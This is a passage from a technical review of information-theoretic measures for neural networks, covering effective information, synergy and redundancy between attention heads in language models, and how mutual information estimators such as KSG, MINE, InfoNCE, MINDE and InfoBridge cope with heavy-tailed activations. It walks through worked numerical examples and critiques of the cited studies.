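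The cancellation works only if both systems use the same L and the average log-determinant does not depend on it. The second condition holds for linear networks but not for nonlinear ones. If the one-dimensional network computes tanh(x) instead of x, the formula gives 3.6 nats for L = 1 and about −988 nats for L = 1,000, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative. The correct value for the larger range is about 0.7 nats, because little more than the sign of the input can be inferred from the output. The formula fails because tanh is almost flat over most of the larger range, and the logarithm of a slope close to zero is a large negative number. Yang and colleagues build the network that makes the predictions with leaky ReLU, which has no such flat regions.

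Another problem is that their formula for the difference omits the factor of ½ in front of the error term, as does Zhang and Liu's version. Anyone who uses it as printed will double the contribution of differences in prediction error.

### A few huge errors

Extreme values can also lower the estimate by increasing the prediction error. Suppose the network that computes y = x has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, but one output in a thousand is also too high by 10. The mean squared error rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1, which makes σ about 32 times larger.

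Zhang and Liu also allow a Laplacian error model, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They use it when the network was trained to minimize absolute error instead of squared error. If b is the mean absolute error, the entropy of the noise is ln(2eb) per output. The table shows the results of both models for L = 1.

| Error model | Without the huge errors (nats) | With the huge errors (nats) |
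|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, from the mean squared error | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Laplacian, from the mean absolute error | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The true information is about 3.9 nats in both cases, because anyone can recognise an output that is too high by 10 and correct it. The Laplacian model loses much less because it counts a huge error in proportion to its size rather than to its square. It would still fail if the errors were large enough, and its estimate would fall below zero if the rare errors were 1,000 instead of 10.

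An extreme activation can raise effective information if it sets the range and lower it if the network predicts it badly. Both can happen in the same analysis, so a plausible total could result from two large errors that offset each other.

### A score for trustworthy circuits

*Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) proposes using effective information to judge whether part of a language model is working properly. A transformer circuit is a set of attention heads and feedforward blocks that appears to carry out a particular task, such as recalling a fact. The paper's Effective-Information Consistency Score is meant to show, from a single run of the model, when a circuit is behaving coherently and is "thus likely trustworthy". Krasnovsky expects lower scores when a model hallucinates.

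The score starts with a Gaussian approximation to effective information. It imagines adding small Gaussian noise to a component's input and uses the Jacobian J at the current activations:

EI_G = ½ ln det(I + αJᵀJ).

Here α is the variance of the added input noise divided by the variance of the output noise. The method calculates EI_G for the whole circuit, subtracts the sum of EI_G over its parts, replaces any negative result with zero, and divides by the whole circuit's EI_G. It then divides the result by 1 + C, where C measures how badly the linear maps between components predict the actual activations.

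Heavy-tailed activations do not violate the Gaussian assumption here, because the noise is imaginary and Gaussian by definition. But α, like L, has to be chosen. Consider a circuit that adds the outputs of two parallel branches, each of which passes on its input unchanged. With α = 1, the whole circuit has 0.80 nats and the branches have 0.35 each, so the first part of the score is about 0.14. With α = 4, the whole circuit has 1.42 nats and the branches have 0.80 each, so the score is zero. Krasnovsky suggests setting α to 1 or adjusting it to keep the values in a convenient range.

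The example also shows that duplication can raise the score. Both branches do exactly the same thing, and the circuit scores above zero only because adding their outputs strengthens the signal relative to the noise. By contrast, two components in a chain always score zero when α = 1, however well they work together.

Massive activations can distort C, which divides the size of the prediction errors by the size of the activations. For example, two connected components might each have one coordinate of −1,278, which the linear map predicts exactly, and 5,119 ordinary coordinates with a median magnitude of 0.4, for which it predicts zero. C would then be about 0.02, which indicates near-perfect agreement. Without the massive coordinate, C would be about 0.7.

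The testing so far does not support the claim about trustworthiness. Krasnovsky leaves validation on language models to future work and reports only a simulation of a six-node linear circuit, in which the score falls as noise increases. But the simulation's code also makes the two branches less alike as the noise increases. The effective information term depends only on the branches' weights, so it falls only because of that programmed change. The abstract of Krasnovsky's journal version, published in December 2025, mentions no test beyond a toy example.

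### Arguments over a fixed range

Defenders of effective information want a measure that describes a system's mechanism and not the data it receives. Yuan and colleagues argue that uniform inputs achieve this, because every starting state counts equally and the result depends only on the transition probabilities. Hoel and colleagues justify uniform noise as the natural choice for someone with no prior information about the input. Marrow and colleagues add that uniform noise shows how a network would respond to unfamiliar inputs.

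Chvykov and Hoel accept that the range is a choice, but argue that every causal model requires one. No experimenter can manipulate every particle in a system, so a causal claim always concerns a limited set of interventions. On this view, effective information measures how well a system's behaviour matches what someone can do to it, and a causal question has to specify the range of interventions.

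There is some evidence that uniform inputs are useful in practice. Yang and colleagues trained a network on a simulated epidemic, leaving out all states in which a third or less of the population was still susceptible. The version trained to maximise effective information predicted the full set of states better than the alternatives they tested. But the inputs in this experiment had a natural range, because shares of a population lie between 0 and 1.

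Critics also question the theory's method of grouping states. According to Yang and colleagues, Eberhardt and Lee object that maximising effective information can produce ambiguous groupings and break commutativity, the requirement that grouping the states and then moving forward one step should give the same result as moving forward and then grouping. A grouping could also be trivial. If a compressed state is always 1, a network can predict it without error, which would lead to a very high score under Zhang and Liu's formula. They avoid this by requiring that the compressed state can be used to reconstruct the original.

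For language models, the more serious problem is that the noise can be unlike anything the network ever processes. In LLaMA2-13B, a range of ±1,278 would include the largest massive activation, but more than 99.9% of uniform draws from it would exceed the median magnitude of 0.4. Nearly every coordinate would then be extreme at once, whereas in real text only a couple are, and only at particular tokens. A range based on typical activations would leave out values that the network cannot work without. An analyst could instead hold the massive coordinates at their usual values and add noise only to the others, each within its own typical range. The result would still depend on those ranges, but it would describe the network close to its normal operating state.

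## Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

Two attention heads may carry the same information, different information, or information that is available only from both together. Mutual information adds these kinds of information together, while information decomposition is meant to separate them. Researchers have used decomposition to argue that the middle layers of large language models integrate information much as parts of the human brain do. Experiments give some support to the rankings of heads behind this claim, but the amounts of information are much less certain.

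### Partial information decomposition

Suppose two units each output 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. Either output alone carries no information about Y, because both values of Y remain equally likely. The two outputs together determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. This bit is synergy, which is information available only from several variables together. If the two units always gave the same output and Y equaled it, either unit alone would provide the whole bit, and the bit would be redundancy.

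Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources carry about a target into redundancy R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergy S:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so researchers need a further rule. A common choice, the minimum rule, sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). According to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, this rule is canonical for Gaussian variables but may be unsuitable for others, where it still gives an upper limit on redundancy. An upper limit on R is also an upper limit on synergy, because the equations imply

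S = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + R.

For example, if Y is 1 only when both units output 1, the units carry 0.81 bits about Y together and 0.31 bits each. The minimum rule gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas get 0.31 bits of synergy for the same example using another definition, which counts only what someone could learn about Y from a signal that reveals nothing about either unit alone.

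The minimum rule fails more clearly when Y consists of both outputs. Each unit then carries 1 bit about Y, and the two bits are independent, yet the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy because it compares only the amounts of information. *Partial Information Decomposition*, a page in the documentation of the dit software package, lists an axiom that excludes this result. It requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here, when the target is identical to the sources. The problem also arises when Y consists of noisy copies of two independent Gaussian variables, so Gaussian data do not make the rule reliable when the target has more than one coordinate.

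### Decomposition over time

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, extended the method to time series. The sources are the present values of two series, and the targets are their next values. Information can be redundant, unique to either series or synergistic in the present, and likewise in the future, which makes sixteen combinations, called atoms. The calculation has three steps:

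1. Estimate nine mutual informations, between the present of the first series, the second or both, and the future of the first, the second or both.
2. Apply the minimum rule to each combination. Redundancy that stays redundant, for instance, is the smallest of the four values that link one present to one future.
3. Subtract the atoms lower in the hierarchy, so that nothing counts twice.

With the minimum rule, this procedure can find synergy between independent series. For example, if two independent Gaussian series each have a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive values, each carries 0.83 nats about its own future and none about the other's, so all 1.66 nats should be unique information. But step 2 treats the 0.83 nats that each series carries about the joint future as the same information. After the subtractions, persistent synergy (synergy that stays synergistic) is 1.66 nats, persistent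 redundancy is zero, and four other atoms are negative. If one series is less predictable than the other, persistent synergy is twice the information that the less predictable series carries about its own future.

*A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition, which avoids this. It finds the smallest total information compatible with every pairwise relationship between a present and a future value, and counts only the information above this minimum as higher-order. The higher-order part was close to zero for a test system in which each series depended strongly on its own past, and large for a Gaussian version of exclusive-or.

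### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the time-series method to attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they used the experts instead of the heads. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and generate a 100-token response to each.
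2. At every token of the response, record the norm (length) of each head's output vector, which gives one series of 100 numbers per head.
3. Decompose every pair of heads, and average persistent synergy and persistent redundancy over time, prompts and each head's partners.
4. Rank the heads on both measures and subtract one rank from the other.

Heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. Earlier work by Luppi and colleagues found a similar division in the human brain, between regions involved in complex thought and regions that handle sensation and movement. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and emerged gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the pairwise values as network connections. As in the brain, the synergy network had short paths between its nodes, while the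 redundancy network divided into clusters.

They then tested whether the synergistic heads matter more. Removing heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Noise in the redundant heads had the smallest effect.

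In their last test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads, with five runs per condition. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0). Under supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They take this as a sign that synergy supports generalisation more than memorisation, though the evidence comes from one small model and one type of task.

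### Which density model the studies used

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not name a density model, but they probably used a Gaussian one. They cite a software library whose main function uses a Gaussian model and the minimum rule by default, according to Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*. Riedl and Rosas also state that the study used the minimum rule, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The Gaussian model remains an inference because the redundancy formula in the study's methods section sums over discrete target values, although norms are continuous. The library can also handle discrete data, according to Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid's documentation!*.

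In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do state that they used a Gaussian estimator, the minimum rule and a delay of one token. They recorded head norms while models answered ten school mathematics questions. In Qwen3-8B, synergistic heads again clustered in the middle layers. Four other models showed broadly the same pattern, though the synergistic region started earlier in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy in Gemma 3 12B fell most when they removed the synergistic heads first and least when they removed the redundant heads first.

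Zhang and colleagues also found evidence, without using information decomposition, that the middle layers play a special role. They trained classifiers on one set of words ("cat dog dog cat") to recognise patterns such as ABBA from what each layer added to the residual stream, then tested them on another set ("oil pig pig oil"). The classifiers transferred best in the middle layers, where the last word was harder to recover.

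### Skewed norms, trends and short series

The fact that a norm cannot be negative does little to undermine the Gaussian assumption, because the length of a vector with 128 independent Gaussian coordinates is itself nearly Gaussian. Heads that are inactive at most tokens and respond strongly at a few are a bigger problem, because their norms are skewed. The massive activation at the first token should matter less, since Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded activations only during the response.

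A single burst of activity can produce a large redundancy estimate. Suppose the norms of two heads are independent noise, except that both rise by 20 standard deviations for the same ten consecutive tokens out of 100. The Gaussian formula gives about 0.7 nats of persistent redundancy. If the observed frequencies are treated as probabilities, the minimum rule with the true mutual informations gives only about 0.24 nats. A burst in only one head can have the opposite effect and hide dependence. Zhang and colleagues standardised each series before the decomposition, but this does not reduce the error, because the Gaussian formula does not depend on scale.

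Trends in the norms over a response also look like redundancy. Norms might drift simply because each new token has more earlier text to attend to. If a steady drift accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two norms and the rest is independent noise, the Gaussian formula with the minimum rule gives 0.51 nats of persistent redundancy and 0.05 nats of persistent synergy. Norms that change slowly but independently look synergistic instead, as in the example with a correlation of 0.9.

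These two effects could produce synergy in the middle layers and redundancy in the outer layers even if the heads did not interact. This would happen if norms in the outer layers drifted together while norms in the middle layers varied slowly and separately. Training could create this difference, so its absence early in training does not rule out this explanation.

Short series add further errors. Zhang and colleagues exclude a pair of heads only if it has fewer than five time steps. Five steps provide four observations of the two heads' present and next values. Once the mean is subtracted, these are too few to determine the covariance matrix of the four variables, so its determinant is zero and the Gaussian estimate of the total information is infinite. Most answers to mathematics questions are much longer, so this may rarely have mattered.

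With 100 tokens, there are 99 observations, and they are not independent. When Liardi and colleagues tested their own measure on Gaussian data, its error became acceptable for larger systems at about 1,000 samples and fell below 1% for all systems at 10,000. Averaging over many prompts and pairs reduces random error but not a bias they all share.

Synergy is also more sensitive to such errors than redundancy. *DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the minimum rule, persistent redundancy depends on only one of the nine mutual informations, while persistent synergy depends on four or six. On two-variable Gaussian systems, its estimator had an average error of about 0.001 for persistent redundancy but 0.018 to 0.036 for persistent synergy, even with 100,000 time points for training.

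### What the interventions support

The ablation results can be informative even if the values in nats are wrong. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues subtract ranks, so if every synergy estimate were ten times too high, they would still have removed the same heads in the same order. Zhang and colleagues subtract the scores themselves, so the same error could change the order of the heads. But both experiments test the order the researchers actually used and show that, regardless of what this order measures, it picks out heads that matter for the model's behaviour.

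For the same reason, the experiments cannot validate the values or show that synergy is what makes these heads important. Any score that favoured important heads would pass the test. Since the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, a score based on depth alone might do nearly as well. Both studies drew their random heads from across the network, though Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers. A stronger test would compare synergistic heads with others from the same layer that have similar average norms and persistence over time.

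Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the norm of a head's output is a simplification, since the output can change direction completely without changing length. Both studies also analyse only pairs of heads, so they would miss synergy that requires three or more.

### Remedies

Each of the available remedies addresses only some of these problems.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Problems that remain |
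|---|---|---|
| Ranking the values before using the Gaussian formula | Skew and extreme values | Nonlinear dependence, trends, the minimum rule |
| Normalising flows | Non-Gaussian data | Trends, short series |
| Diffusion models | Non-Gaussian data | The minimum rule, short series |
| Test systems with known answers | Unsuitable redundancy rules, coding errors | Peculiarities of the real data |
| Null models | Persistence, trends, sampling bias | Errors that arise only when heads interact |

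Liardi and colleagues applied the ranking approach, in the form of a Gaussian copula, to a simulation of nonlinear brain activity. Their higher-order measure was largest where the simulation produced sustained oscillations. This is plausible, but there were no known values to compare it with.

Normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks, transform each variable before the decomposition. If the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian, the Gaussian formula is exact. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind handle only one target, whereas a time-series decomposition has two futures. Their method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, to estimate all nine mutual informations without assuming a Gaussian distribution. But it still applies the minimum rule, so even perfect estimates would give synergy between independent series.

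Exact solutions for small discrete systems can reveal that kind of error. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking the analysis on exclusive-or, copying, a system where Y is 1 only if both sources are 1, and a system with only unique information. The last system distinguishes the minimum rule from stricter definitions.

Null models need to preserve each head's persistence. Shuffling individual time steps destroys persistence along with any interaction, so two unrelated but slowly changing heads would appear significantly synergistic. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling whole blocks of a time series instead. Another option for language models is to pair one head's recorded norms from one prompt with another head's from a different prompt. This requires no new measurements and keeps persistence and any trend tied to token position, but removes interaction within a response. If the middle layers still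 looked synergistic under this pairing, interaction between heads could not be the explanation.

### O-information and grokking

With many variables, a full decomposition becomes impractical, and researchers often use the O-information instead. For n variables it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)],

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except Xⱼ. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative one that synergy does. Three copies of a random bit give +1 bit. Two independent bits and their exclusive-or give −1 bit.

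One application is the study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later abruptly begins to generalise. Riedl and Rosas cite a 2024 study by Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo that documents a shift between synergy and redundancy during grokking, and conjecture that representations are mostly redundant during memorisation and become synergistic when generalisation begins. They propose testing whether the O-information of the hidden units changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy. If it instead drifted smoothly along with training accuracy, that would count against the conjecture.

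The outcome could depend on the entropy estimator. For example, if three otherwise independent Gaussian units all increase by 1,000 on the same 0.1% of inputs, entropies calculated from covariances give an O-information of about 2.96 nats, but the true value is about 0.008. If such outliers shrank during training, the estimated redundancy would fall sharply even if the units' relationship on typical inputs stayed the same. Ranking each unit's values before calculating the covariances would remove nearly all of this error.

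### Should claims of emergence rest on decomposition?

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. The same criterion would apply to attention heads, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

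Their example for agents is an experiment by Riedl in which each agent in a group of ten AI agents chose a number, and the group tried to make the sum match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The groups showed synergy over time, and the result held against a null model designed to account for persistence. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination.

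Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy rule, and that no redundancy rule is best for every purpose. They warn that Gaussian estimates may be wrong for non-Gaussian activations, and that synergy accumulates error because it is calculated by subtracting several large estimates. They also accept that synergy in observed data does not establish a causal mechanism, because observing a system, unlike measuring its effective information, involves no intervention.

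The choice of rule is a more serious problem than this list suggests. One of their tests for emergence is whether two parts carry positive synergy about their joint future. Under the minimum rule, two independent series, each with a correlation of 0.9 with its own past, would pass with 0.83 nats, although neither affects the other. Riedl's experiment also used a second redundancy rule, but that rule also gives false synergy when the target consists of two independent bits. Following Riedl and Rosas's reporting guidelines would expose the error, because they call for a second rule from a different family and for the test system with only unique information. Requiring researchers to state and defend these choices would make claims of emergence easier to test, but the evidence for a synergistic core does not yet meet that standard.

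## How other mutual information estimators cope with heavy tails

The Gaussian formula, bins and assumed noise all impose a shape or scale on the data in advance. Other estimators rely more on the samples, by measuring distances between points, training a network to recognise genuine pairs, or modelling how the data are distributed. Researchers have mostly tested these estimators on simulated data, where the true mutual information is known.

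### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, introduced the best-known nearest-neighbour estimator, KSG. If X and Y are dependent, points that are close in X also tend to be close in Y. The method turns this into a number in three steps:

1. For each of the N points, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y.
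2. Count how many points lie within that distance in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y).
3. Calculate ψ(k) + ψ(N) − the average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

Here ψ is the function from the Student's t correction, and it is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are independent, many points are close in X but far apart in Y, so the counts are large and the result is near zero. The counts can't fall much below k, so the result can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), which is about 6.9 nats for 10,000 points and k = 10.

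KSG handles outliers well when each variable has one coordinate. In the earlier example of a shared outlier, 1,000 is added to both variables at 10 of 10,000 tokens. With k = 3, the ten outliers are one another's nearest neighbours, and the estimate averages about 0.008 nats, which is the true value. The Gaussian formula gives 3.11 nats. With k = 10, each outlier has only nine others nearby, so its tenth neighbour is an ordinary token nearly 1,000 away, and the estimate misses some of the mutual information.

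Exact repeats cause a different error. When a prompt begins with a special start token, that token's vector is the same every time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are identical and X and Y are otherwise independent. With k = 3, the formula then gives about 0.12 nats instead of the true 0.056, because the distances between the repeats are zero, which makes their neighbor counts zero too. Adding tiny random noise to every value corrects this.

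The more serious problem is that one coordinate of a vector can dominate the distances. If a vector has 100 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and one outlier feature with a standard deviation of 20, that feature accounts for 80% of the average squared distance between two tokens. It then mainly determines which points KSG treats as neighbours, even if all the dependence is in the other coordinates.

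Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents this, but a massive activation inflates its coordinate's standard deviation, which can shrink the coordinate's ordinary values until they hardly affect the distances. Even with equal scales, KSG can underestimate the information when only a few coordinates are related. Czyż and colleagues standardised every coordinate and tested vectors in which only two pairs of coordinates were related. KSG's estimate was about 70% of the true mutual information with 5 coordinates on each side and about 10% with 25.

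### Networks that recognise genuine pairs

Variational estimators train a network, called a critic, to give each pair (x, y) a score T. The training data include real pairs and shuffled pairs, which match each x with a randomly chosen y. Each estimator then puts the scores into a formula:

MINE: E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[exp(T)]

NWJ: E_real[T] − E_shuffled[exp(T − 1)]

InfoNCE: log K + E_real[log( exp(T(xᵢ,yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) )]

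In InfoNCE, K is the number of pairs in a batch, and the critic is trained to identify the right y for each x among the K candidates. The version printed by Foresti and colleagues leaves out log K, without which the result could never be positive. With exact averages, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE are all variational lower bounds, so they cannot exceed the true mutual information, whatever critic is used. For MINE and NWJ, the best critic equals the pointwise mutual information, log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], plus a constant.

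MINE and NWJ are vulnerable to rare events because they average exponentials. In the shared-outlier example, both values of a real pair are outliers one time in a thousand, compared with one time in a million if the variables were independent. The pointwise information of such a pair is therefore log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Suppose the critic instead scores these pairs at 20 and all others at 0. About 99% of the time, a shuffled set of 10,000 pairs contains no pair of outliers, and MINE gives 0.02 nats, more than twice the true value. In the other 1% or so, a single pair of outliers adds exp(20)/10,000, or about 48,500, to the average, and the estimate drops to about −10.8. With the same scores, NWJ drops to about −17,800 because it doesn't take the logarithm. The average over all possible shuffles stays below the true value, but about 99% of individual MINE estimates exceed it.

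Clipping, which limits the size of the exponentials, prevents these drops. But the second term then no longer penalises scores above the limit, so the estimate can exceed the true mutual information.

InfoNCE avoids the problem because it compares each genuine pair only with the others in its batch, so a pair can contribute at most log K, where K is the batch size. This keeps the estimate stable but also prevents it from exceeding log K. In tests by Foresti and colleagues with 8 or more coordinates on each side, InfoNCE gave between 6.23 and 6.24 nats whether the true value was 16 or 128. The batch size of 512 had capped the estimate at log 512, which is about 6.24.

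A critic also has to extrapolate into regions with little data. Czyż and colleagues trained the NWJ estimator on 5,000 points from two-variable t distributions and compared the critic's scores with the true pointwise information. The scores did not match the true values for one or two degrees of freedom, but were closer for three, five and eight.

### The log N limit

The cap on InfoNCE is a special case of a general limit. According to Foresti and colleagues, McAllester and Stratos proved in 2020 that no distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound calculated from N samples can exceed order log N. "Distribution-free" means the guarantee holds whatever distribution produced the data.

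For example, suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is the index of the interval containing X when the range is divided into n equal parts. X determines Y, so the mutual information is log n. But 10,000 samples can contain at most 10,000 different intervals, whether n is a million or a billion, and log 10,000 is about 9.2 nats. If the true value is 20 nats, observing every interval would take at least exp(20), or about 485 million, samples.

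An estimator can give a value above this limit, and the value can be right, but it then depends on assumptions about the distribution. For example, the Gaussian formula relies on the assumption that the data are Gaussian when it gives 50 nats from 10,000 samples. The limit matters for language models because two layers with thousands of coordinates can share far more than 10 nats, and no realistic dataset could be large enough to establish such a value without assumptions.

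### Normalising flows and learned copulas

Generative estimators make such assumptions by modelling the distribution. The most direct approach fits separate densities to X, Y and the pair, then averages the log ratio. Errors in the tails can be large. At a value of 20, the log density of a t distribution with three degrees of freedom is about −10.8, while that of a standard Gaussian is about −201. If one value in a thousand is 20, using the wrong model shifts the average by about 0.19 nats. The errors in the three densities need not cancel, because the marginals of the fitted joint density may differ from the densities fitted to X and Y.

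Normalising flows, the invertible networks mentioned in connection with synergy, avoid fitting separate densities. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) trains one flow to transform X and another to transform Y. The transformations preserve the mutual information, so an analyst can use a simple model of the transformed pair, such as a single Gaussian. Foresti and colleagues cite the paper's result that the error is at most the divergence between the transformed data and the model, provided that the model's marginal distributions are those of its joint distribution.

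Flows also fix the ranking method's problem with vectors, because they transform each vector as a whole. If a flow makes each vector exactly Gaussian, the Gaussian formula gives a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound can still leave out non-Gaussian dependence, such as the shared scale of t variables.

An isolated outlier makes a flow hard to train. Training penalises improbable values, and under a standard Gaussian a value of 1,000 adds about 500,000 nats to the loss, so a few outliers can dominate the early stages. The flow must also shrink the empty gap between the ordinary values and the outliers from almost 1,000 to nearly nothing, which a smooth network can only approximate.

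Learned copulas replace the single Gaussian with a more flexible model. In the approach Foresti and colleagues describe, flows first remove each vector's marginal distribution, and the average log density of the remaining copula gives the mutual information. A sufficiently flexible copula could represent the shared scale of a t distribution or a small group of outliers. But shared outliers add density in a tiny corner of the copula, where one sample in a thousand falls, so the model needs enough samples there to learn that density.

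### Diffusion and bridge estimators

Diffusion estimators measure how much knowing Y helps a network remove noise from X. MINDE-C, the conditional version of the MINDE estimator, works as follows:

1. Add noise to X at many different levels.
2. Train a network to estimate the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. It does so once with Y as an extra input and once without.
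3. Add up the squared differences between the two scores over all noise levels:

I(X;Y) ≈ ∫ (g(t)²/2) E‖s(xₜ | y) − s(xₜ)‖² dt,

where g(t) sets how quickly the noise grows. If X and Y are independent, knowing Y does not help and the difference is zero. MINDE-J, a related version, learns scores for X and Y jointly.

Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBridge*, use random paths instead. For each pair, the method draws a noisy path that starts at x and ends at y, known as a Brownian bridge. A network learns to predict the velocity needed to reach the end from the current position, once for real pairs and once for shuffled ones. The mutual information is

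I(X;Y) = (1/2ε) ∫₀¹ E‖v_real − v_shuffled‖² dt,

where ε is the amount of noise in the paths. The formula is exact if the network learns the velocities perfectly and the average magnitude of Y is finite.

Both methods minimise squared error, so extreme values dominate their training. In the shared-outlier example, about 0.2% of shuffled pairs combine an outlier with an ordinary value and require a velocity of about 1,000. With ε = 1, these pairs account for more than 99% of the initial loss on shuffled pairs. Large values also raise the upper limit that Foresti and colleagues derived for the error of MINDE-C, because one term grows with the square of the largest vector length. Raising that length from 4 to 1,000 makes the term 62,500 times larger, though the actual error may grow much less.

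Foresti and colleagues point out that MINDE underestimates very strong dependence because even the smallest noise level it trains on is above zero. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the true mutual information is 10 nats, but adding noise with a variance of 0.001 to each variable lowers it to 3.1.

Outliers can make added noise hide most of the mutual information even at ordinary levels of dependence. Suppose two variables have unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, or 1.96 nats of mutual information, except at one token in a thousand, where both equal 1,000. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the variance of the ordinary values to about 0.001. Adding noise of the same variance to both variables then reduces the mutual information between those values to 0.14 nats. InfoBridge faces a similar problem because Kholkin and colleagues stop the paths just before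 the end, at t = 0.999, where the noise still has a variance of about 0.001ε. A smaller ε helps, but may make the velocities harder to learn.

### The first broad benchmark

Most early tests of estimators used Gaussian data, sometimes with simple transformations. The benchmark by Czyż and colleagues was the first to cover a wide range of other distributions, including many with long tails. In its forty tasks, each of the two variables has between 1 and 25 dimensions, and the true mutual information is at most 2 nats. The main comparison used 10,000 points per task and repeated each estimate ten times.

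In a separate study, they lengthened the tails gradually. One series raised the magnitudes of Gaussian values to increasing powers, and another lowered the degrees of freedom of a t distribution. KSG and the neural estimators were nearly perfect when the data were close to Gaussian but got worse as the tails grew. With few degrees of freedom, they significantly underestimated the information. The t distributions were an especially hard test because the underlying Gaussian variables were independent, so the only dependence to detect came from their shared scale.

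Shortening the tails of the t data with the inverse hyperbolic sine (asinh) improved performance, but it stayed far below performance on Gaussian data with similar dimensions and mutual information. Czyż and colleagues suspected that much of the information lies in regions that samples rarely reach. They left open why KSG fails and described accurate estimation with long tails as an unsolved problem.

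### Cauchy data and the asinh repair

Kholkin and colleagues tested InfoBridge on the same benchmark, with 100,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples. They found it about as accurate as MINDE overall, except on Cauchy data, which follow a t distribution with one degree of freedom. The theory behind InfoBridge does not apply to these data because a Cauchy variable has no finite average magnitude. In 100,000 draws, the largest magnitude is typically around 90,000.

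Applying asinh before estimating removed most of the error. With one coordinate on each side, the estimate was 0.26 nats and the true value was 0.22. With two on each side, the estimate was 0.48 nats and the true value was 0.43. On transformed t data with two degrees of freedom, the estimates were 0.31 and 0.45 nats, and the true values were 0.29 and 0.45.

The transformation is

asinh(x) = log(x + √(1 + x²)).

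The asinh function turns 1 into 0.88 and 1,000 into 7.6. The true mutual information stays the same because the function always increases, so no two values of x give the same result. Czyż and colleagues prove the general rule using the cell-based definition of mutual information. Any way of dividing X into cells has a matching way of dividing asinh(X), with the same probability in each cell.

Asinh would also reduce the effect of massive activations. The value of −1,277.5 in LLaMA2-13B becomes −7.85, and the median magnitude of 0.4 becomes 0.39. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the massive activation's contribution to the coordinate's variance falls from about 400 to 0.015. But massive activations remain a separate group, so an estimator that needs a smooth distribution without gaps may still perform poorly.

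The result also depends on the scale of the activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the median activation magnitude is 31.2, which asinh turns into 4.1, so positive and negative values would form two groups with few values between them. Dividing the activations by their median magnitude before applying asinh avoids this and doesn't change the true mutual information.

### High mutual information with long tails

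Kholkin and colleagues also compared Gaussian vectors with versions whose magnitudes they raised to the power 1.5, which lengthens the tails but preserves the mutual information. The table shows the estimates in nats from 100,000 training samples, with ε = 0.01 for InfoBridge.

| Estimator | Gaussian, true value 10 | Longer tails, true value 10 | Gaussian, true value 80 | Longer tails, true value 80 |
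|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBridge | 10.35 | 9.92 | 79.76 | 84.24 |
| MINDE-C | 9.59 | 8.31 | 56.27 | 40.63 |
| MINE | 6.51 | 3.18 | 8.08 | 3.74 |
| InfoNCE | 5.14 | 4.11 | 3.80 | 2.74 |

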